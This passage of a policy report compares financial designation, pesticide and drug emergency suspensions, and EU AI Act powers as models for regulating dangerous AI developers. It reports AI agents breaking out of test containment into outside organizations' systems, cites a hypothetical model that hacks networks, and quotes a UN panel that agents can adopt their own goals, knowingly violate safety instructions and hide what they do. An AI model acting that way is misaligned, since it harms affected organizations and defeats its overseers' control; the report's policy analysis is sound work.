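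The proposal also includes what its supporters call an "off-ramp". After a preliminary evaluation of a company, FSOC would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the threat, and would generally expect them to address material risks within 180 days. If they did not, FSOC could continue toward designation. The off-ramp and the ordinary notice and hearing could together take 300 days, on top of the time spent on the activities-based approach and the cost-benefit analysis.

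The guidance in force can determine whether FSOC may designate a company. Suppose an insurer's failure would do $1 trillion of damage, and supervision would halve the chance of failure at a cost of $2 billion a year. If the chance of failure is 1% a year, supervision prevents an expected $5 billion of damage annually, well above its cost. If the chance is 0.2%, supervision prevents only $1 billion, and a cost-benefit test rules out designation. Under the 2023 guidance, FSOC could designate the insurer at either probability because the damage from a failure would be the same.

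The break-even point in this example is 0.4% a year. Few people could say with confidence whether a company that has never failed is above or below it. FSOC proposes to soften the test by using ranges, counting benefits it cannot quantify, and not requiring a finding that distress is "reasonably likely". Even so, a company's lawyers would have several more estimates to challenge.

The guidance is not binding, and FSOC may depart from it if it acknowledges the change and gives reasons. This is a form of guided discretion. But a company can still use the guidance to challenge FSOC in court. MetLife won partly because FSOC had departed from the guidance without admitting it.

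The 2023 guidance partly responded to that defeat. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2023), FSOC reasoned that Collyer's ruling on the likelihood of distress rested partly on guidance that FSOC had now replaced. FSOC also argued that the court had overlooked the statute's wording on extra factors, which count only if FSOC "deems" them appropriate, and it had not done so for cost. Another law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell (2023), thought the changes could make new designations easier. No court has tested FSOC's arguments, because FSOC has not designated any company since.

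A definition is also harder to change if it is in FSOC's main guidance document. In 2019 FSOC bound itself to seek public comment before changing that document. In 2023 it moved its methods for analyzing risk, including the meaning of "threat", into a separate framework that it could change without comment. The 2026 proposal would move them back into the main document. A later FSOC that wanted to restore the lower bar would then have to go through a months-long public comment process, unless it used the emergency power, which the proposal leaves intact.

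No final version of the proposal had appeared by early December, so the 2023 guidance still applies. In July, staff briefed FSOC on the public comments, and FSOC planned to keep working on a final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), which covers FSOC's next reported meeting, does not mention the guidance.

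FSOC has not designated any company under that easier guidance either. Guidance seems better at preventing designations than at prompting them, because demanding guidance can stop a willing majority, or at least give the company a good case in court, while permissive guidance cannot make reluctant officials vote to designate.

### Whether the bar should be higher

The main supporters of the proposal are FSOC's own members. The *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2026) record Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent arguing that the early designations had exposed the weaknesses of relying on action against single firms. He argued that clear rules about activities reduce uncertainty and so lower the cost of capital. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, agreed that the bar for designation should be very high.

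Critics of designation worry most about treating similar companies differently. If two insurers sell the same product and the Financial Stability Oversight Council designates one, the other can sell it without the extra costs. Customers may then switch for reasons unrelated to quality, and the risk may move with them. Travis Hill, chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said that designation inevitably means picking winners and losers.

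Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026), which the advocacy group signed with Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund and the Sierra Club, replies that FSOC has no authority to regulate activities and can only make recommendations, which regulators are free to ignore. The comment adds that rules on activities are a poor answer when the danger comes from one firm. This seems right as far as it goes, and the proposal partly concedes it by keeping designation in reserve. The strength of an activities-based approach depends on the powers of the agencies that receive the recommendations and on their willingness to act.

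Both camps agree that a financial collapse is hard to predict, but they draw opposite conclusions. Hill called projecting the effects of distress across such varied companies "an extremely difficult task" and sees this as a reason not to single any of them out. Public Citizen and its co-signers think the same difficulty makes a cost-benefit test unworkable, because it is much easier to calculate what supervision costs a firm than what avoiding a crisis is worth. They point out that Bear Stearns and Silicon Valley Bank looked healthy shortly before they failed.

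Under the 2026 proposal, FSOC would have to show that the benefits of designating a company justify the costs. Since nobody can predict these failures well, doubt would tend to protect the company. FSOC admits that financial crises can arise from combinations of shocks with no clear precedent. It also names delay as the proposal's main economic cost, in cases where designation would have dealt with a threat more effectively. These concessions are significant because Congress created the designation power to prevent a rare and very expensive event.

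Supporters make a stronger argument when they ask whether designation would help, because a regulator can be right that a company is dangerous and still put it under rules that don't reduce the danger. Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency that supervises national banks, argued that a cost-benefit analysis lets FSOC check whether bank-like regulation would reduce the particular risk that a company poses. Hill doubted that requirements written for large banks would work for many other kinds of business. The critics say little in their letter about whether designation would help.

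Public Citizen and its co-signers also argue that companies take more risk when designation is a remote prospect. Kydland and Prescott's reasoning about expectations supports this argument. But FSOC hasn't designated any company in 12 years, so most companies probably already think designation is very unlikely.

Some of these people and groups have a direct stake. Gould worked for MetLife during its designation, and he told FSOC that the designation was one of the worst abuses of government power he had seen. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and groups representing investment managers had asked the Treasury to repeal the 2023 guidance. Public Citizen and its partners want FSOC to use designation against climate-related financial risk.

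Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, supported the proposal but called designation itself flawed and said only Congress could fix it. Lise Kruse, a state regulator who sits on FSOC without a vote, asked for a durable, broadly accepted process. FSOC has not had one in the last seven years, and companies can reasonably expect the test to change with the next administration, which undermines the predictability that supporters of the higher bar want.

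### What would carry over to AI developers

A legislature could adapt section 113's test for AI quite easily. An authority might designate a developer if a serious failure involving its models could threaten public safety. The hypothetical California developer could meet that test in April, with its count still at 43. Designating the company would also cover its next model, which matters in an industry that replaces its products every few months. The European Commission's power of designation, by contrast, applies to particular general-purpose models.

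The dispute over likelihood would also recur. Officials could ask how much damage the model would do if it escaped, or they could multiply that damage by the chance of an escape. The April count is some evidence of the damage but almost none of the chance. Financial regulators can consult market prices, company accounts and the history of failed firms, while officials judging a new kind of AI failure would have far less evidence. A law that required them to estimate the probability might give them a power they could seldom use. Legislators should decide in the statute whether to require that estimate, because FSOC left the question to guidance and has changed its answer repeatedly.

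The Federal Reserve's role would be harder to copy. FSOC could place AIG under an agency that had supervised large financial companies for decades. California's emergency office lacks even basic investigative powers under SB 53, so putting a developer under its supervision would have little effect until the state hired supervisors and wrote standards for them to apply.

The case for starting with activities is also weaker in AI, because it assumes that existing agencies have authority over the risky practice and know more about it than a central council does. That holds for much of insurance, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act created such an authority. The worry about winners and losers depends on how many developers an authority designates. If three companies lead the field, designating one could badly distort competition, while designating all three would be close to writing a general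 rule.

An off-ramp suits AI fairly well, since a developer usually understands its own model better than officials do and may be able to fix the problem more cheaply. But 180 days is too long, because the California developer's count nearly quadrupled in half that time. An authority could shorten the period, or offer the off-ramp only to a developer that agreed to keep the model off outside networks in the meantime.

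Some AI developers could also end their designation the way GE Capital did. A company could withdraw a dangerous model or restrict who may use it, then ask at the yearly review for its designation to be lifted. Neither step would help if the model's files had already leaked.

The MetLife ruling gives some idea of the record officials would need. A judge applying the same test would probably expect them to explain how the findings from the 43 simulated networks apply to real ones, and to use that reasoning to estimate the damage. The judge would not require proof that a catastrophe was coming. Officials who had published guidance would have to follow it or explain why they had not.

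If the authority sent its notice at the end of April and everyone used the full period that section 113 allows, the decision would become final in late August. If progress continued at the pace of the earlier months, the model would be taking over every network in the test by June. An emergency waiver would put the company under supervision much sooner, but the resulting inspections and stricter standards would not shut down a model that is already breaking into networks.

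## Emergency orders that take effect before a hearing

Designation puts a company under closer supervision but can leave its product in use for months. Two older US laws, one for pesticides and one for drugs, let officials take a product off the market before holding a hearing if it poses an "imminent hazard".

Both powers let an agency suspend a license. A company cannot sell a pesticide without a registration from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), or a new drug without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Permanent removal is slow because the company can demand a full hearing, so the emergency power lets the agency suspend the license in the meantime. A frontier developer in California holds no license to suspend, so the legislature would have to write the power as an order to stop, as some bills in Congress do. It would also have to decide who must prove what.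 With pesticides, whoever wants to keep a product on sale must show that it is safe enough.

### The parts of an emergency power

Pesticide law gives EPA three procedures for acting against a product, of which cancellation is the slowest. In an emergency order on the weedkiller DCPA, published in the Federal Register (2024), EPA assumed that a cancellation hearing would take at least 18 months. In the meantime, EPA's administrator can suspend a registration to prevent an imminent hazard, but normally has to offer the company an expedited hearing first. A federal court estimated in 1979 that this process takes three or four months. If that is too long, the administrator can suspend the product at once, before notifying the company.

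To order an ordinary suspension, the administrator must find that the risks of continued use would probably outweigh the benefits during the time cancellation takes. To issue an emergency order, the administrator must also find that there isn't time even for a suspension hearing. The statute does not define "emergency", so EPA follows the 1979 court's reading and asks whether serious harm is likely before that hearing could finish.

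Drug law has no intermediate procedure. If the health secretary finds an imminent hazard, the secretary can suspend the drug immediately and hold the hearing afterward. The table's pesticide column comes from the U.S. Code's *Administrative review; suspension*, and its drug column comes from the U.S. Congress' *P.L. 75–717* (1938), the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as later amended.

| | Pesticides | Drugs |
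|---|---|---|
| Required finding | An imminent hazard, and an emergency that leaves no time for a hearing | An imminent hazard to public health |
| Who decides | EPA's administrator | The health secretary or acting secretary, who may not delegate the decision |
| Notice to the company | After the order | Promptly after the order |
| Hearing | Starts within 5 days of the company's request, unless both sides agree to wait | "Expedited", with no number of days |
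| End of the order | Expires after 90 days unless EPA has begun cancellation | No expiry date |

An emergency order can outlast the 90-day limit if EPA gives notice that it intends to cancel the product. The order can then stay in force until the cancellation proceedings end, which may be 18 months later or more. The limit still stops officials from using an emergency order as a permanent ban that they never have to defend.

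An emergency order can bind people other than the company. EPA's order against DCPA prohibited anyone from selling or using the pesticide, including farmers who had already bought some. They could only return it to the manufacturer. An AI law could similarly prohibit people from running copies of a model they had already downloaded, although that would be much harder to enforce.

Neither law requires proof that the product has hurt anyone. FDA's regulation, in the eCFR's *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions*, lets officials declare an imminent hazard "at any point in the chain of events" that may lead to harm. For pesticides, courts have told EPA to consider the severity, immediacy and probability of the harm, the public benefit of continued use, and the quality of the information. EPA compares an emergency order to a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue while still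 deciding whether to grant a longer one. An emergency order can therefore rest on less evidence than the final decision.

A pesticide company can also sue immediately. Filing the lawsuit does not pause the emergency order, and the judge may pause it only after finding that it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or procedurally improper. The Constitution also limits government action before a hearing.

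### DCPA and the 11-year wait

Farmers used DCPA, also sold as Dacthal, mainly on crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions. By 1999, EPA had signs that DCPA affected the thyroid in rats. In 2013, EPA told AMVAC, the only manufacturer, to submit more than 20 studies. According to the EPA (2024) announcement of the emergency order, one of them, on thyroid function in adults and in the developing young, was due by January 2016. AMVAC submitted it in August 2022, four months after EPA started proceedings to suspend a DCPA product for missing data.

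The study found that a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight disturbed thyroid hormones in fetal rats, while a dose ten times higher had no adverse effect on the mothers' thyroids. EPA estimated that some workers who handled DCPA were receiving as much as 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day. In humans, similar disturbances before birth can cause low birth weight and lasting damage to brain development. Doctors would be unlikely to trace a child's learning difficulties to a weedkiller, so officials who waited for reports of injuries might never have received any.

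EPA published its assessment of these risks in May 2023 but did not issue the emergency order until August 6, 2024. It spent much of the intervening time discussing restrictions with AMVAC, which gave up most uses on turf and proposed buffer zones around fields. In March 2024 EPA warned the company that it might seek an emergency suspension, and in April AMVAC stopped selling its remaining DCPA. EPA decided that this was not enough because it could not enforce the company's promise, growers still held unknown amounts of DCPA, and it found no practical restrictions that would make continued use safe.

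By then, 11 years had passed since EPA first asked for the data, and almost 38 years since its previous emergency suspension, in October 1986. EPA spent most of the 11 years waiting for the thyroid study, but it also took two years to act after receiving it. If EPA had begun an ordinary suspension in May 2023, a four-month hearing would have ended that September. An 18-month cancellation hearing starting that May would have ended in November 2024, three months after the emergency order.

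EPA had already suspended DCPA once, on a simpler ground. In August 2023 it suspended the product used to manufacture the weedkiller because AMVAC still owed it other studies. It lifted that suspension in November, after AMVAC supplied enough data, although EPA's own assessment had found serious risks to fetuses six months earlier. The missing studies were an easy trigger to prove, but they had little to do with how dangerous DCPA was.

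AMVAC quickly requested voluntary cancellation after the emergency order. EPA's *Dimethyl Tetrachloroterephthalate (DCPA); Final Cancellation Order for Pesticide Registrations* dates the public notice of that request to August 29. EPA announced the cancellation on October 22, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Current Status of Dimethyl Tetrachloroterephthalate*. Because the cancellation was voluntary, EPA never had to defend its evidence in a contested cancellation hearing.

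### Phenformin and the uncertain death toll

Phenformin controlled blood sugar in adults with diabetes who did not depend on insulin, but it could cause lactic acidosis, a buildup of acid in the blood that killed about half of the people who developed it. An FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended taking the drug off the market in October 1976. On April 22, 1977, the Health Research Group, a consumer organization, petitioned the health secretary, Joseph Califano, to suspend it. FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings two weeks later and held a public hearing on the petition on May 13. Califano ordered the suspension on July 25, 94 days after the petition.

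Seven doctors and six patients sued to stop Califano. Federal judge Corcoran's *Memorandum and Order* described the evidence Califano had used. Norway and Canada had discontinued phenformin, and diabetes clinics in several major American hospitals no longer used it. FDA calculated that the drug was killing between 4 and 60 patients a month and that withdrawing it through the ordinary process could take another 6 to 12 months.

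Califano used five criteria: the severity of harm during the ordinary proceedings, the likelihood of that harm, the risk to current patients of losing the drug suddenly, whether officials had other ways to protect the public, and whether FDA would probably withdraw the drug in the end. The last criterion means that an emergency decision depends partly on the expected outcome of the ordinary one, so officials who expect to lose the full hearing have little reason to act before it.

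Under the order, Califano allowed general sales of phenformin for another 90 days and arranged limited distribution to the few patients for whom its benefits outweighed its risks. The challengers objected that the law did not provide for this, but Corcoran found it reasonable. FDA's estimates imply another 12 to 180 deaths in those 90 days if use continued unchanged, though some doctors presumably switched their patients sooner. For AI, a similar phase-out could make officials less reluctant to shut down a model that hospitals and banks depend on.

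The challengers also objected that much of the data was old and that experts disagreed about it. Corcoran rejected both arguments, since officials had established the size of the risk only by re-examining the data after the May hearing, and a decision is not arbitrary just because respectable scientists oppose it. Allowing emergency orders based on old data seems right, because otherwise the public would be exposed to a hazard for longer whenever officials had been slow to recognize it. But it also lets officials use an emergency order to make up for their own delay, as EPA arguably did with DCPA.

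There is little sign that either danger was growing when officials acted, but they knew more than before and had fewer alternatives left. EPA learned of the danger to fetuses from a new study, then acted once it had given up on AMVAC's proposals. With phenformin, most of the evidence already existed, but the petition put a specific question before the secretary, which led FDA to estimate the number of deaths. A right to petition could similarly force a decision about AI, even if each month's numbers looked only slightly worse than the last.

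### What "imminent" covers

The doctors and patients argued that an imminent hazard had to be a crisis. Corcoran disagreed and followed earlier rulings on pesticides, which required only a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the ordinary proceedings. Under this reading, whether a hazard is imminent depends on how long those proceedings take. A danger that will cause serious harm in a year is imminent if the proceedings take two years, but might not be if they take two months.

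This definition suits slowly growing dangers better than the everyday meaning of "imminent" does. Suppose a product brings benefits worth 2 units a month, while its expected harm is 1 unit this month and doubles every three months. Over an 18-month cancellation proceeding, the expected harm totals about 242 and the benefits 36, so officials could find an imminent hazard today. Over a three-month suspension hearing, the expected harm is only about 3.8 and the benefits 6, so the company should get its hearing before the order takes effect. If officials waited two months, the expected harm over the next three months would be about 6.1, compared with benefits of 6, and they would also have grounds for an emergency order.

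Proving that the growth will continue would be difficult. If the expected harm stayed at 1 a month, it would total 18 over the same 18 months, half the benefits, and there would be no imminent hazard. A company's lawyers would therefore concentrate on the forecast. Neither the DCPA case nor the phenformin case depended on such a forecast, because officials in both were measuring harm at current levels of use. The hypothetical California developer's four monthly counts would be a much weaker basis for an order.

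The word fits less well when harm is irreversible and comes all at once. DCPA could permanently harm an individual child, but a late order still protected children whose mothers had not yet been exposed. An order would achieve far less after someone had stolen a model's files and copied them around the world. Officials would need to act before the theft, when it might still be unlikely.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that thieves will take the files during the proceedings and cause 5,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 100 units, which could easily exceed the benefits of leaving the model running, but few judges would call 2% a substantial likelihood. One could argue that a 2% chance is enough under pesticide law, which defines an unreasonable adverse effect as "any unreasonable risk", because a small chance of a catastrophe may be such a risk. But EPA reads the court rulings as requiring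 a greater likelihood of harm for suspension than for cancellation.

Under the same statute, officials can also find an imminent hazard if continued use would involve an "unreasonable hazard" to the survival of an endangered species. This wording does not require extinction, an irreversible loss, to be likely. A legislature could similarly let officials act on an unreasonable hazard of a specified irreversible AI event, such as the theft of a dangerous model's files, and use "imminent hazard" for harms that build up over time.

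### Why officials have used these powers so rarely

EPA has used its emergency power against pesticides at least three times. Dow Chemical challenged the earliest of the three suspensions in 1979, and a court refused to pause it, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Dow Chem. Co. v. Blum* records. EPA suspended the weedkiller dinoseb in 1986 and DCPA in 2024. No secretary had used the emergency power over drugs before phenformin, and there is no clear case since. Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025), a law firm's commentary, says that until August 2025 FDA had not suspended a product while also proposing to withdraw it. That overlooks phenformin, but it suggests there have been few if any other cases.

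One explanation is that the powers are too hard to use, and the best evidence for it is the case of the pesticide dinoseb. EPA began to doubt dinoseb's safety in the spring of 1986, when preliminary studies suggested that it could cause birth defects and make men sterile, and issued the emergency order that October. Farmers in the Pacific Northwest, who said they had no substitute, sued the following April over potential crop losses of $39.2 million. According to Crowell & Moring's *EPA's First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA* (2024), EPA lost in the appeals court in 1988 because it had not given itself enough time to study the economic effects and had looked only briefly at the alternatives.

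EPA's fast order on dinoseb failed in court, and the agency did not issue another for 36 years after the ruling. The defeat may have made officials cautious, but the timing does not prove it. The ruling required only a "rough and ready" comparison of risks and benefits, and the judges in the Dow and phenformin cases had sided with the government. Losing also did not mean that EPA was wrong about dinoseb. In June 1988 it cancelled the registrations and allowed restricted use of existing stocks, and an appeals court affirmed that decision in *Northwest Food Processors Association v. Reilly*. The ruling probably changed how EPA prepares emergency orders more than its willingness to issue them. Before suspending DCPA, EPA consulted the Department of Agriculture and assessed the benefits crop by crop.

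The other explanation is that officials seldom need to issue an order because companies withdraw dangerous products when threatened with one. AMVAC delivered its overdue thyroid study within months of EPA's move to suspend a product, and stopped selling DCPA within weeks of the March 2024 warning. A recent vaccine case also fits, although it arose under a separate law with a lower standard. An FDA center director, rather than the health secretary, can suspend a vaccine's license on "reasonable grounds to believe" that the vaccine is unsafe for some intended use and therefore a danger to health.

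The vaccine was Ixchiq, which protects against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya. FDA's suspension letter cites 32 reports of serious adverse events, including 21 hospitalizations and 3 deaths. FDA had approved stronger warnings on August 6, 2025, but then received evidence that an FDA memorandum calls more compelling. On August 21, the manufacturer, Valneva, gave no sign that it would stop distribution voluntarily, and FDA suspended the license the next day. Morgan Lewis thinks such suspensions could give FDA considerable leverage in negotiations. Valneva later asked FDA to revoke the license, and FDA did so in January 2026 (*Biologics License Voluntary Revocation*, 2026).

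In these cases, companies gave in once officials had started to act or were visibly preparing to. The cases are weaker evidence that a power has much effect merely by existing. AMVAC was more than six years late with its study and kept selling DCPA for 11 months after EPA published its assessment. EPA had not used the emergency power since 1986, so AMVAC may not have seen it as much of a threat.

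Such orders are rare partly because officials often have milder remedies. In the 1980s the Health Research Group asked another health secretary, Margaret Heckler, to ban two anti-inflammatory drugs. She refused and chose to revise their labels instead, according to *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*, a report in the Pink Sheet, a trade publication. Califano had also considered new labels for phenformin but concluded that they would not reduce its use quickly enough.

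## The European Commission's powers over AI models that cross no threshold

The emergency powers over pesticides and drugs depend on a license that officials can suspend. The EU's AI Act requires no license for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. But it gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers over these models that neither California nor New York has created. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect the models, ask companies to withdraw them from the European market, and fine companies that refuse. It can use several of these powers over a model that has crossed no threshold, and some of them without showing that anyone has broken the law.

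The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. In the amended text, which the European Commission publishes article by article, *Article 52*, *Article 90*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* set out most of the steps from a signal to a restriction. In these articles, "shall" imposes a duty, while "may" lets officials decide not to act.

### Classification by number or by decision

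The Act imposes its heaviest duties on companies that provide models with "systemic risk". They must address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among these risks.

Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* provides two routes for classifying a general-purpose AI model as one with systemic risk. The first leaves officials little discretion. A model "shall" be classified this way if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has them. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission must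 reject an unsubstantiated argument.

The second route is designation by the Commission, which may decide, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific advisers, that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those required by the first route. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which it can update itself. The Act's preamble, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, gives examples such as the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

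Suppose the hypothetical California developer trained its model with 6 × 10^24 operations and sells access to it in Europe. The presumption does not apply, but that does not mean the law treats the model as harmless. With the April count at 43, the Commission could base a designation on the model's autonomy and its use of hacking tools. It would still have to show that the model's capabilities or impact matched those of high-impact models, a test that addresses danger only indirectly. A small model that was excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else might not qualify. If it could do almost nothing else, it might not even count as general-purpose.

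Designation puts the provider under the heavier duties but leaves the model on the market. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, whereas FSOC must re-examine its designations every year whether or not the company asks.

### From an alert to a request for withdrawal

The scientific advisers are a panel of 60 independent experts, whose appointment the Commission announced on June 1 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, if they have "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. Since suspicion is enough, the panel could probably send one about the California model in April, well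 before anyone could prove that it was dangerous.

The Commission does not have to act on an alert. It may use its powers to assess the matter after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, and Article 90 sets no deadline. But an alert is official and puts the experts' reasons on file, which probably makes inaction more awkward.

The next step is usually an evaluation. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model after consulting the Board, either to check the provider's compliance when its documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It may investigate systemic risks only in models already in the systemic-risk category. The Commission might therefore have to designate the California model before investigating its risks, even though it would want an evaluation before deciding whether to designate it.

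An alert may offer a way around this, because Article 90 covers any general-purpose model and lets the Commission use its powers to assess what the panel has reported. Without an alert, the Commission could send written questions or start with a compliance check.

Providers must give the Commission access to a model if it requests access for an evaluation. Before August 2026, the Commission needed the provider's consent. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. It also quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, who says that blocking an evaluation is now "finable on its own".

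Article 93 then lets the Commission request three kinds of measures "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the basic duties that apply to all providers of general-purpose models;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

Withdrawal is the most drastic measure the Commission can ask for under Article 93, but it has the fewest written conditions. Read literally, the article lets the Commission ask for a withdrawal without an evaluation or a breach of the law. A court would probably expect more, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, and it would be strange if a withdrawal needed less evidence than a new safeguard. Cautious officials would therefore evaluate the model first.

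The Act allows fines for providers that ignore a Commission request. A European Commission page of questions and answers puts the maximum at 3% of global annual turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission may also hold a "structured dialogue" in which a provider offers commitments, and may then make those commitments binding. This is its gentlest way to impose a binding restriction, but it depends on the provider making an acceptable offer.

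The table lists these steps and two powers from elsewhere in EU law that deal with urgent cases and with products that comply with the rules.

| Step | Wording | Does it need a breach of the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a model with high-impact capabilities (Article 51) | Shall | No |
| Designating another model (Articles 51 and 52) | May | No |
| Sending a qualified alert (Article 90) | May | No, a reason to suspect is enough |
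| Using powers after an alert (Article 90) | May | No |
| Evaluating a model (Article 92) | May | No |
| Giving the evaluators access (Article 92) | Shall, for the provider | No |
| Requesting measures to reduce a risk (Article 93) | May | No, but it needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| Requesting restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | May | The article does not require one |
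| Ordering interim measures (Regulation 2026/1755) | May | Yes, at first sight |
| Acting on a high-risk system that complies but presents a risk (Article 82) | Shall | No |

### Access, replies and urgent measures

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out much of the procedure. It took effect on August 10, eight days after the enforcement powers began.

Evaluators can receive all the access that the provider's own employees have. This may include the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), source code and hosting infrastructure. The Commission can also require the provider to stop logging the evaluators' activity where necessary to protect the evaluation. This should make it harder for the provider to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

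Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. Once the provider has the findings, it can ask to see the file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' business secrets removed. The rest of the file goes only to a few named outside lawyers and experts, who may not pass it on to the company. The right of access excludes internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel.

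The 21 days apply to findings that could lead to a fine. The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects makes the matter urgent. It could, for example, keep a model off the market.

This is the closest European equivalent to the order against the weedkiller DCPA. Unlike US pesticide law, however, the regulation sets no expiry date for an interim measure and no date for a hearing. An AI provider that wanted the measure suspended would have to ask the EU's courts.

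The provider might also argue that the Commission had given itself a power that the Act does not contain. Articles 92 and 93 do not mention interim measures, and the Commission adopted the regulation under provisions about how it conducts evaluations and imposes fines.

### Dangerous models that comply with the law

The Commission can order interim measures only on a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence suggests a breach at first sight. This lowers the standard of proof, but officials still need evidence of a breach, not just of danger. EPA, by contrast, could issue its emergency order on DCPA without accusing the manufacturer of breaking any rule.

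For a model already in the systemic-risk category, this requirement may be fairly easy to meet. The provider has a broad duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and if its model is about to do serious damage, that is some evidence that the provider has breached the duty. The duty is in effect a standard, so the Commission can allege a breach without pointing to a specific rule.

But a provider might follow the best available practice and still have a dangerous model. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a release from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (separate from the EU's panel), gives two readings of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. If that reading is right, the Commission could probably find an infringement.

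The UN panel considers the other reading more serious. Current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they are doing. If nobody yet knows how to prevent this, it is harder to say which duty a careful provider has breached.

The requirement is much harder to meet for a model the Commission has not designated. Its provider owes only the basic duties, such as keeping documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The Commission could look for a missing document, much as EPA first suspended DCPA over missing studies, but a company that had met these duties would be safe from an interim measure. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that companies generally have until August 2, 2027 to bring some older models into compliance, so the Commission may be unable to find a breach for those models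 before then.

To restrict the California model, the Commission would probably have to either designate it and wait for the provider to breach its new duties, or request its withdrawal under Article 93. If the provider refused, the Commission could open proceedings, send its findings, wait at least 21 days and impose a fine, but the model could stay on sale during that time.

A provider's refusal to withdraw a model might itself count as the infringement needed for an interim measure. This is debatable because Article 93 does not explicitly oblige providers to withdraw a model, whereas Article 92 explicitly obliges them to give access.

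EU legislators dealt with the same problem differently for high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring and medical care. Article 82, reproduced in RGPD's *Compliant AI systems which present a risk*, covers a system that obeys the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. If a national authority evaluates the system and finds such a risk, it "shall require" the company to remove it without undue delay. The authority has discretion over the finding, but must act once it has made one.

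Article 82 does not apply to a general-purpose model itself, although a company may build a high-risk system on one. The nearest provision for models is the Commission's power to request risk-reducing measures after an evaluation. Like Article 82, this power does not require a breach, but the Commission can find a serious risk and still choose not to act. Legislators could close much of the gap by applying Article 82's wording to models, or by allowing interim measures when an evaluation has found a serious and urgent risk.

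### The first test

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that during tests, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems and Anthropic's had broken into those of three outside organizations. The incidents prompted bills in the US Congress. Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, dates Anthropic's disclosure to July 30. The next day, Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public. An official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

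The Commission gained its enforcement powers two days later. It had already said that it preferred to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which the AI Office and a provider discuss the provider's practices, and to use formal powers if these were not enough.

The Commission then sent two sets of information requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), published on September 9, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had confirmed general requests to a selection of leading developers, which the Commission did not name. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said in October that these requests covered subjects such as security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

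The AI Office sent the second set of requests, about the incidents, to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found them insufficient. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel contributed questions after a special meeting on October 9. Euronews reported the requests on October 14, so the AI Office probably sent them between those dates.

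On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), these could begin in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of December 6, unnamed sources had described the planned investigations, but the Commission had not announced them.

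More than four months had passed since the disclosures. The delay is weak evidence about how the Commission would handle an emergency, because the known attacks were over before it had any power to intervene. To order interim measures, it would have needed to show an urgent risk of serious damage, such as a likely repeat. The Commission is also under little legal pressure to impose a fine quickly. It has five years from the conduct, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

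The companies may have a good defense, because both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers told reporters in October that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. As adopted in 2024, the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

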